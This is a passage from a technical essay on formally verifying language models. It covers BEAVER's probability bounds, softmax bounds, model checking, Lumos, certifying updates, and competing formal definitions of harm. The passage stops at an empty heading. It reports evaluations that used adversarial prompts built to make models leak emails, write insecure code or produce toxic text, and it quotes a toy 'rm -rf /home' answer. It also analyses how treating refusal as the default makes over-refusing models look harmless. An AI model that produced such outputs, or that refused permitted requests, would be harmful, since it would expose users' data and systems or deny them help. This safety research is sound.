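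A limit on the length of a weight change could guarantee something about behaviour if someone had already proved a safe radius at least that large. The zero-knowledge proof would then let an auditor confirm that a secret update stays within that radius. But the limit of 3.0 for each feedforward matrix in GPT-2 was set by a policy rather than calculated from a margin. For comparison, in the classifier with a lead of 2 and a final-layer input of length 10, a change of 0.141 was enough to erase the lead.

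## What can be proved about large language models

A large language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and samples one. It can therefore answer the same prompt in many different ways, unlike the classifiers and controllers in the earlier sections, which always return the same output for the same input.

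A language model's token probabilities come from softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so the model has some chance of writing any text unless its developer cuts off the unlikely tokens. The claim "this model never writes a harmful answer" is therefore false of any model that samples from its full distribution. Verifiers usually prove claims of this kind, but a specification for such a model has to limit the probability of a harmful answer instead.

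### How fast the possibilities grow

An image verifier can cover infinitely many pictures with one box because pixel values vary continuously. Text is discrete, with no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a box around a sentence's embedding, like those in the safeNLP benchmark, consists mostly of points that correspond to no text.

The alternative is to treat each text separately, and there are far too many. Current vocabularies contain about 150,000 tokens, so the number of sequences of length L is 150,000ᴸ:

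- 2 tokens: 22.5 billion
- 16 tokens: about 7 × 10⁸²
- 32 tokens: about 4 × 10¹⁶⁵

An undecided ReLU at most doubles the number of pieces a verifier has to consider, while each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 150,000. There are more possible texts of eighteen tokens, roughly a sentence, than there are pieces in a collision-avoidance network with 2³⁰⁰ of them.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every prompt in the domain, because any prompt it skipped could be the one that fails. Methods that work on real models therefore cover a single prompt or a random sample of prompts, and usually only short answers.

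### Exact bounds through softmax

One line of work tries to extend the worst-case proofs of earlier sections to transformers. The main obstacle is attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. Attention computes a score for each of those tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The weights also share a denominator, so raising one score lowers every other weight.

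Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Suppose a verifier has already shown that each score sⱼ lies in some interval, and needs the lowest possible value of the weighted average

(c₁·e^s₁ + … + c_K·e^s_K) / (e^s₁ + … + e^s_K).

If one score increases while the others stay fixed, this ratio only rises or only falls. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations to check. Sorting the values cⱼ reduces that number to K + 1, because at the minimum the smallest values have their highest allowed scores and the rest have their lowest.

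For example, let three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and let each e^sⱼ lie between 1 and 2. The four candidates are 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the minimum is 0.75. Plain intervals would put each weight between 0.2 and 0.5 and give a lower bound of only 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method that uses only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound than theirs. A tighter bound would require information about how the scores depend on each other.

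The tests used small image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20% to 78% for a network that tells the digit 0 from 1, and from 0.1% to 1.2% for all ten digits. On selected small attention blocks, the method took less than a tenth of a second per problem, compared with several minutes for branch and bound.

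The networks had a single attention block, while even GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the score intervals tend to get looser with each layer. The specification was that the label stays the same, so there was no test for "unsafe". Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantee for models of useful size.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

A verifier can use only a model's output probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a fixed test. The test can be any deterministic program that reads the complete answer and accepts or rejects it.

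BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished answer and runs one forward pass of the model to get the probability of each possible next token. When an answer is complete, BEAVER applies the test. The total probability of the answers accepted so far is a lower bound on the chance of passing, and 1 minus the total probability of those rejected so far is an upper bound. Both bounds hold at every step, so the user can stop at any time.

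In a toy example from the paper, the prompt is a request for a command that lists files, and the test rejects any answer containing a command that deletes files or changes permissions. The model assigns probability 0.30 to "ls -la", 0.18 to "ls" and 0.10 to "echo ~". All three pass the test, so the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer is 0.58. The model assigns 0.09 to "rm -rf /home", which fails, so the upper bound is 0.91. The other 0.33 belongs to less probable answers that BEAVER has not resolved. BEAVER needs only eight forward passes to compute these bounds.

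BEAVER avoids the exponential growth because the probabilities of all partial answers of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. For answers of up to 32 tokens, checking every partial answer above that tolerance therefore takes fewer than 32,000 forward passes, however large the vocabulary is. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this type can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER.

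They ran it on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, and each prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The tests for "unsafe" were:

- Privacy: the answer contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- Code: the answer matches one of 64 patterns for insecure C or C++ code.
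- Toxicity: Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives the answer or any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5.

The table shows how many prompts BEAVER proved risky (more than a 10% chance of failing the test), proved safe (at most 10%) or left undecided.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / undecided | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
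| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks and a few seconds on the privacy task. With 32 prompts running at once, a set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one high-end GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model.

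These proofs take impressively little compute for models with 70 billion parameters, but they prove less than their labels suggest. A model that fails on a "safe" prompt 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. The privacy test also counts a correct guess as a leak. Each prompt shows the model five addresses from the same domain, and if they all follow one pattern, the model may be able to work out the sixth without having memorised it.

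Length is a more basic limit. Answers could have at most 16 tokens on the privacy task and 32 on the others, and BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the cap as complete. A proof of safety therefore doesn't cover tokens past the cap. Raising the cap doesn't help much, because each answer becomes less probable as it gets longer. If the likeliest token at every step has a probability of 90%, even the likeliest answer has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens and about 10⁻²³ after 500. Nearly all the probability then belongs to answers too rare to examine one by one.

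Risk is often easier to prove than safety. If an answer has become toxic after five tokens, every continuation fails too, so BEAVER can reject them all at once. To prove safety, it has to follow acceptable answers to the end. Refusals are hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, 301 samples of reasoning on the toxicity task ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified only one of the answers that followed as safe.

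Those experiments also show that the method is far from covering a reasoning model. BEAVER could bound only the answer that follows one sample of reasoning, so the guarantee over all possible reasoning was statistical. On the code task, the same model's draft passed the test in some samples, and 49% of those samples led to an answer certified as risky. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

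### Proving that a rare harm is possible

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Its method also searches the tree of partial answers, but steers the search toward harmful ones. It takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, compares the model's average internal activity on each group, and explores partial answers that have a high probability and activity close to the harmful group's average. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the search finds less of the harmful probability, but the bound stays sound because the total probability of the harmful answers found cannot exceed that of all harmful answers.

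In the experiments, models including Microsoft's Phi-4 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 responded to prompts asking for dangerous or illegal help, with answers of up to 128 tokens. In the main experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. This test also flags warnings that mention a listed term, and it misses harmful answers that use other words.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, random sampling found no harmful answers. For one prompt to Llama 3.2, sampling gave an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of a harmful answer, at 95% confidence, while the search proved a lower limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For Phi-4 on another prompt, the lower limit was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The experiments drew only from the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, which could have excluded the listed terms altogether, so a positive lower limit shows that those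 terms can still appear. But a tiny lower limit is no evidence that the true probability is tiny, because a search that found nothing would give a lower limit of zero even for a model that fails half the time.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, giving both a similar budget. On the toxicity task with Gemma-3-12B, their version proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47.

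### Model checking the first few tokens

Engineers have long used model checking to verify systems that move between a finite number of states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text by treating every partial answer as a state. Its tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a cap k, and assigns the remaining probability to a single end state. A standard model checker can then compute, for example, the probability that the text ever mentions men more often than women.

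The checks covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and four short openings, such as "The player won because", each continued for between 2 and 10 tokens. The predicates covered gendered terms, similarity to a known copyrighted sentence, positive or negative sentiment, and readability. For Mistral-7B, checking five tokens produced about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours. The resulting probability of a male-leaning continuation was 3.65%.

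That figure is exact for the reduced model but covers only part of what Mistral might write. With α = 0.8, the tokens kept over five steps may account for only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability. In the readability experiment, α was 0.6 over ten tokens, which could leave as little as 0.6%, or less where the cap of three tokens applied. Several of the reported probabilities are zero, which means that the most likely continuations don't have the property. The true probability could still be large. BEAVER handles discarded tokens more carefully by adding their probability to its upper bound.

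### From one prompt to many

A proof about one prompt is of little use to a developer whose users will type millions of others. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The developer builds a graph whose nodes are facts, questions or parts of a scene, and writes rules for picking pieces of it at random and turning them into prompts. One specification links related harmful questions and turns each random path through them into a conversation. Lumos draws independent samples, runs the model on each, and applies the developer's test of behaviour.

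The result is an average-case guarantee, usually a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is a range for the true failure rate calculated from the number of failures in a sample. The calculation doesn't require access to the weights, so it works for models of any size, including closed models and those that read images. Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave an incorrect or unsafe response at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also used BEAVER inside Lumos to show with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information for a distribution of adversarial prompts.

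Wadhwa and colleagues did the same with their own 300 prompts. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy distribution were risky for each of the five models. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end isn't.

The computation needed depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. If all 300 prompts had passed, up to 1.2% of prompts from the distribution could still fail. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require about 37,000 prompts without a failure, which would take roughly two days on one GPU at BEAVER's speed on the code task. Even then, the guarantee would cover only prompts drawn from the stated distribution.

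### Translating the model into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has finitely many states and reads a text one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a number attached, and the automaton multiplies the numbers along each possible route, then adds up the results. Standard algorithms can decide whether two such automata are equivalent, which would be useful after an update.

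The translation starts from a transformer with one attention layer and rewrites attention as a running calculation that keeps two totals, the numerator and denominator of the softmax average. It then fills a table with the output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. A standard decomposition recovers an automaton from the table, exactly if the table's structure is simple enough and approximately otherwise.

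With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, the table has about 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth has prevented them from trying the method on real transformers. They also don't define an unsafe text, so for now the result is a theoretical link between two kinds of model and can't be used to certify safety.

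### When the weights change

Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the weights they verified. Results from the other methods also apply only to the model as it was when analyzed, but some of the work can still be used after an update.

BEAVER's tree is the best candidate for reuse after an update, because its verdicts are about texts, and "rm -rf /home" deletes files whichever model wrote it. A developer could run the new model on the stored answers and add up their new probabilities. In the toy example, suppose the update lowers "ls -la" from 0.30 to 0.20 and raises "rm -rf /home" from 0.09 to 0.15, leaving the other stored answers unchanged. The bounds move from [0.58, 0.91] to [0.48, 0.85], which are sound for the new model. On the toxicity task, BEAVER spends 73% of its time running the classifier, so keeping the verdicts would save most of that time. If the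 new model gives much of its probability to answers that aren't stored, the bounds will be loose and the search will have to continue, much as IVAN's does when an old proof no longer works.

The harmful answers in Nazeri and colleagues' method can be rescored in the same way. However, Nazeri and colleagues suggest training the model on these answers to make it safer. This would probably make those particular answers rarer and so lower the bound, even if the model had only learned to phrase the same harm differently.

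LLMChecker's states and the entries in the automaton's table depend on the old probabilities, so they have to be recomputed after an update. A Lumos program can stay the same, but the model has to answer the prompts again. The old sample of prompts remains valid only if nobody used it to train or choose the update.

The softmax bound could cover future updates, because it needs only intervals for the scores and values, and those intervals could allow for a box of weights as well as a box of inputs. The intervals would be much wider, though, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi keep the weights fixed. The certified boxes for text classifiers didn't require bounds on attention because the language model stayed unchanged.

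### How a small change per token adds up

Rescoring answers requires the new weights. To certify a future update, or one whose weights are secret, a developer would need to combine an old certificate with a limit on how much the output probabilities can change. Total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. If the old model's answer was acceptable with probability at least P, and the distance between the two models' answer probabilities is at most D, the new model's answer is acceptable with probability at least P − D.

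Suppose someone has proved that, whatever the text so far, the distance between the two models' next-token probabilities is at most d. It is then possible to draw a token from each model in such a way that the two tokens match with probability at least 1 − d. As long as they keep matching, both models continue from the same text. Two answers of L tokens therefore match throughout with probability at least (1 − d)ᴸ, which gives

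D ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᴸ.

Suppose d is 0.001 and the old model's answer is acceptable with probability at least 99%. For a 32-token answer, D is at most 3.2%, so the updated model's answer is still acceptable at least 95.8% of the time. For 1,000 tokens, D can be as high as 63%, and the guarantee drops to 36%. An update can reach this limit on D. If the old model never writes a certain banned word and the new one writes it with probability 0.001 at every step, 63% of the new model's 1,000-token answers will contain it. Keeping D below 1% at that length requires a d of about 0.00001.

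A different kind of limit accumulates more slowly. Suppose the proof shows that no score entering the final softmax moves by more than ε, which is ε-equivalence applied to a language model. This implies that d is at most ε/2. It also prevents the new model from favouring a word that the old one practically never wrote, because each token's probability can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The relative entropy between the two models, a measure of how easily samples could tell them apart, is then at most ε²/2 per token. Relative entropy adds up over the answer, and Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy, gives

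D ≤ ε·√L / 2.

| Answer length | D if d = 0.001 | D if ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | over 99.99% | 10% |

For very rare harms, even 3.2% is far too much, and the factor is more useful. Over 1,000 tokens with ε = 0.002, the probability of any set of answers can grow by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance would stay below one in 18,000. But someone would first have to prove the one-in-a-million limit for the old model, and BEAVER's bounds were on average at least 0.4 percentage points apart, even on the short privacy answers.

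Neither BEAVER nor the other methods for single prompts take this step. They lack the limit on the scores, which would have to hold for every partial answer in a model with billions of parameters. The verification tools that prove ε-equivalence work on far smaller networks, and Scrivens's ball tests on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B relied on estimated constants.

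## What a formal definition of "harmful" would have to say

Every guarantee so far depends on a specification that somebody has already written. For language models, the specifications were narrow tests, such as whether an answer contains an email address from a fixed list. Engineers have written better specifications for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where some concern a real physical danger.

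### A rule for aircraft

The system, called ACAS Xu, advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. It uses seven values: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated in height, and the previous advice. Engineers chose a fixed set of values for the last two and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network has five inputs. The system's five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak or strong turn to either side.

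*Reluplex* (2017), the paper in which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced their verifier, lists ten properties that these networks ought to have. One of them covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying in almost the opposite direction.
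- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

In all such cases, the network's advice must not be "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks that the property applies to.

Engineers could write this rule because the inputs are measurements, so "straight ahead" is a range of angles. There are only five actions, so they could name the wrong one. And everyone agrees that a collision is bad.

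Even so, collisions are not part of the rule. At these speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The rule excludes one plainly wrong piece of advice but doesn't ensure that any other advice would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work, since answering it requires a model of how aircraft move as well as a proof about the network.

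Writing the rules also took trial and error. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the paper reports that this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A different property failed on the one network it covered, and the plan was to retrain that network. In both cases the verifier found a conflict between the rule and the network, and people had to decide which was wrong.

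### From aircraft to assistant

If the network receives a camera image instead of measurements, "straight ahead" can no longer be defined as a range of angles, and the specification has to state which possible images show an approaching aircraft. The safeNLP benchmark has the same difficulty with the meaning of sentences.

If the network writes a message to the pilot instead of choosing one of five actions, the specification has to classify sentences. There are countless ways to word an instruction to carry on, and some messages will be ambiguous.

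Finally, suppose the pilot can ask about anything, such as a medicine, a tax return or a quarrel with a colleague. The network is now a general-purpose assistant, and none of the features that made the aircraft rule possible remain. There is no longer one bad outcome like a collision. Some outcomes are bad for the pilot and good for someone else, and people disagree about whether others are bad.

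### Text, context or effects

A definition of harm for an assistant could apply to the text of an answer, to the answer together with who is asking and why, or to what happens afterwards. To compare these, suppose a locked-out tenant and a burglar ask an assistant the same question about how to open a common door lock without a key, and it gives them the same explanation.

A definition based on text classifies the text the same way for the tenant and the burglar, so it either denies the tenant help or allows the burglar to get it. Its advantage is that a verifier can use it. The tests in the previous section for email addresses, insecure code and toxic language are all of this kind.

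A definition based on context can distinguish a burglar from someone who is locked out, but the network receives only the prompt, and the burglar can claim to be locked out. If both send the same prompt, no setting of the weights will reliably help one and refuse the other, so no network can satisfy a specification that requires this.

A definition based on effects comes closest to what people care about, but the effects may not match the context. The burglar may lose his nerve or may have known the method already, and the tenant may break the lock. None of this appears in the prompt, the answer or the weights.

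### Harm from harmless parts

Several answers can add up to something harmful when each is harmless alone. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a general argument for this. A complex whole w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that determines how they fit together:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

Someone who knows the structure can request each part in a separate conversation. A check on single answers can show that every part is permissible, but it has no access to the other parts or to S. Numerical specifications have the same limitation. If a machine adds ten outputs that each satisfy y ≥ −0.5, the total can still be as low as −5.

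Every part is therefore acceptable under a text definition. A context definition could classify the combination as harmful only if "context" included the person's other conversations, perhaps with other companies' models. An effects definition covers the harm, but applying it requires determining which answers caused that harm.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that whether a text is permissible depends on what its reader knows. If a text is impermissible, a coded version is just as impermissible for a reader who can decode it. They prove that if a model can apply any reversible code, and the checker doesn't know which codes the reader can undo, a consistent rule about outputs must permit all of them or none.

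That theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it doesn't cover checks that see the user's requests as well as the answers, and its proof allows any code, including one whose key contains the harmful content. A reader with such a key learns nothing new from the model. The paper makes a similar concession about combining parts, that a model supplying single letters gives no useful help to someone who must already know the forbidden text to arrange them. Harm in these cases depends on how much the answer added to what the reader could already do, so judging it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the answer.

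### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

Here ā is a default action, and the sum covers every outcome y* it might have produced instead. P is the probability of y* given what actually happened, and U measures how good a result is for the person. The maximum prevents cases where the person gained from canceling cases where she lost.

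Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, so survival rates can't distinguish the treatments. But compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills a fifth of the half who would have recovered on their own.

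Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Under mild conditions on what the person values, a change in how outcomes arise can make a needlessly harmful action score among the best on such an objective, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does the person at least as much good overall with less expected harm. Counting good and bad results is therefore not enough to detect harm in this sense.

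The formula can be used when a causal model exists. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

### Harm as a cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether an action caused a bad outcome. They give each outcome a utility u between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility d, roughly what the person could normally expect. Suppose the action was x and the outcome was o. The action harmed the person if there is an alternative action x′ for which two conditions hold:

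- H1: u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

The harm is strict if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because the definition's test for whether x was a cause hypothetically replaces x with x′ and may also hold some other facts as they actually were.

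In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5 for this injury, 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for being unhurt. If we hold fixed the fact that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence, so steering into it harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because the actual alternative was the worse crash. But Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option, the harm is strict, so the verdict depends on which options the modeller lists.

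### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies both definitions, and the simple comparison behind the first, to cases that philosophers and the two groups of researchers have discussed.

| Case | Simple comparison | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart attack kills a man just before a cannonball would have | No harm | Harm, if only the direct effect counts | Harm |
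| Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin | Harm | No harm, if keeping them is the default action | No harm, unless Robin could expect them |
| A thief takes money, and a friend who sees it replaces the sum | No harm | Harm, if only the direct effect counts | No harm, if the default is the original sum |
| A patient has a rare, severe reaction to the standard treatment | Harm | Harm compared with no treatment, none compared with the standard treatment | Harm |
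| An officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, whom snipers would have shot either way | No harm | No harm | Harm |

The heart attack is a case of preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. The equivalent for an assistant is giving an explanation to a burglar who would have found the same one on a website a minute later. On the simple comparison, the assistant did no harm, and neither did the website, since the burglar never visited it. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that he didn't use the website. Richens and colleagues avoid it by counting only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome, but somebody has to choose those paths.

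Richens and colleagues use the example of a drowning soldier to argue that the freedom to hold facts fixed can also be too broad. One sniper will shoot if an officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the causal definition the officer is to blame for a death he could not have prevented.

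The golf clubs example raises the problem of failing to help, which an assistant does when it refuses a request. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a worried parent whether a rash needs a doctor. If refusal is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula assigns zero harm to every refusal, because it compares refusal with itself. A model that refuses everything would then count as harmless. If the default is a competent answer, the same refusal may be seriously harmful.

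### Choosing the baseline

Beckers and colleagues illustrate how much depends on the default with a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States the waiter can expect a tip, so the customer harms him. In countries where nobody expects one, the customer doesn't, even though the actions, outcomes and utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it. They regard this as an advantage because it identifies what people are disagreeing about, but it is a serious problem for a proof, which requires a single answer.

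Changing the baseline can remove the difference in harm between the two medical treatments. Compared with no treatment, their expected harms were 0 and 0.1. They are equally harmful if each patient's result is instead compared with the best of the three options for that patient, which is roughly what the causal definition does if survival is the default. In Richens and colleagues' model of the patients, treatment 1 kills nobody, but 16% of patients die after it who would have survived with treatment 2. After treatment 2, 16% die who would have survived with treatment 1 or no treatment.

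An obvious baseline for an updated network is the old network. Harm would then mean that a person is worse off than she would have been with the old network's output. Under this definition, a proof that the two networks always agree would establish that the update does no harm, even if they share faults.

### What the verifier doesn't have

To apply either definition of harm, a verifier would need several things that an ordinary verification claim doesn't include:

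- a causal model of how each output affects people
- a utility function for each person affected
- a default action or default utility
- a choice of which causal paths count, or of which alternatives and variables the model includes

A verifier can't derive any of these from the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) treats the causal definition as a promising starting point and proposes checking it against a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For aircraft, the equations of motion provide much of this model. For the explanation about locks, the model would have to predict what a stranger will do after reading it.

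*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI agent's own internal model instead. That removes the need for a separate world model, but a decision that hurts someone can still count as harmless if the agent is wrong about its consequences.

Computation is a further obstacle. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, since it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. They expect the causal models to be small enough that every possibility can be checked. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model can't be checked this way, because a dose can take any value in a range.

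An assistant also affects many people at once. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers and colleagues, extends their definition to degrees of harm and treats combining harms to different people as a separate problem. They argue that adding up the harms, weighted by probability, is one possible rule but isn't always appropriate. Anyone writing a specification for a model with millions of users would have to decide whether a slight harm to many of them outweighs a grave harm to one.

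### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

These difficulties suggest that any specification will leave something out. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this with information theory. The argument uses two quantities. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain it is whether a case is truly harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The steps are:

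- There is a true classification O of cases into harmful and harmless.
- The specification contains some information, I.
- O is external to the specification, so it contains information that I lacks.
- A complete specification would determine O, which would make I(O;I) equal to H(O).
- The last two statements contradict each other, so I(O;I) < H(O).

The step about externality assumes the conclusion, because saying that O contains information missing from I means that the mutual information I(O;I) is less than the entropy H(O). If "external" means only that something outside the specification settles what is harmful, the conclusion doesn't follow. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a notebook in which someone records the result contains that entire bit, even though the result was settled outside the notebook.

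*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) is a short account of the same work, published in October, nine months after the first version. It adds the condition H(O) > 0, which the theorem needs because if every case is harmless, both quantities are zero and neither is smaller. It also attributes the result to externality together with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. But the data processing inequality proves only "less than or equal to", so the strict inequality still depends on externality, and the coin is still a counterexample.

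The January version describes its result as testable, but the passage on testing uses "≤" where the theorem uses "<". The weaker inequality is true of any two variables, so no measurement could contradict it. The October version is more cautious in places. It calls the research ongoing and says complete specification "may be impossible", whereas the January version calls it fundamentally impossible.

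A narrower claim does hold. A specification computed from only the prompt and answer is incomplete if harm also depends on a fact about the person asking that the prompt and answer don't reveal. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who send a certain prompt is a burglar, and the answer is harmful only in that case. Someone who knows the prompt and the answer is still uncertain about harm, by about 0.08 bits. By the data processing inequality, no specification computed from them alone can remove that uncertainty. The argument doesn't apply to a specification that includes whether the person is a burglar.

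Young also expects a gap because people mean different things by "harm". If two people classify the same case differently, no single verdict can match both. But a specification can adopt one person's standard, or a court's, and be complete by that standard, though people may still disagree about whose standard to use.

### One-sided specifications

A specification of harm can be useful even if some uncertainty remains about which answers are harmful. Like a sound but incomplete verifier, it can err on the side of caution and permit only answers that are clearly harmless.

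Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) to measure how well aligned a system is, with lower values meaning more danger. This ratio can be higher for the wrong specification. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers, half of them harmful. A strict specification permits 100 answers, all harmless, while an accurate one permits 500, of which 5 are harmful.

| Specification | Answers permitted | Harmful answers permitted | Young's ratio |
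|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Accurate | 500 | 5 | 0.92 |

The strict specification scores far worse because knowing that an answer is among the 900 it forbids gives little information about whether that answer is harmful. But a proof that a network meets the strict specification rules out harm, unlike a proof that it meets the accurate one.

To exclude harm, a specification has to list what is permitted, not just what is forbidden. The aircraft rule forbids "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, and the language-model tests forbid certain addresses and patterns. A network that violates such a rule is probably faulty, but one that satisfies it may still do harm in some other way.

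A similar approach can put an upper limit on harm when nobody knows the full causal model. The share of patients who die after treatment but would have lived without it can't exceed either the share who die after treatment or the share who survive without it. For both treatments above, this gives a limit of 20%, although the true figures are 0% and 10%. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use such a limit in place of the true harm and still respect a chosen ratio of benefit to harm. Calculating the limit requires only ordinary trial results, but someone still has to choose the baseline and decide what counts as a bad outcome.

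A strict specification makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a model restricted to approved requests and approved answers would work like a large lookup table. Its developer could in principle check every combination of answers for harm assembled from harmless parts, but 1,000 approved answers allow 10³⁰ sequences of ten. A list of permitted outputs can work for a drone with five possible actions, but a general-purpose assistant would no longer be general-purpose under one, so its developers have to use practical stand-ins for a definition of harm.

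## Substitutes for a definition of harm

Developers routinely decide which answers count as harmful without a formal definition of harm. They compare a new model with an old one, restrict what a model can do, forbid anything doubtful, or ask people to label examples. A specification can be based on any of these substitutes, but a proof then establishes only that the model meets that specification. Somebody has to argue separately that meeting it prevents harm.

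### Labels and learned judges

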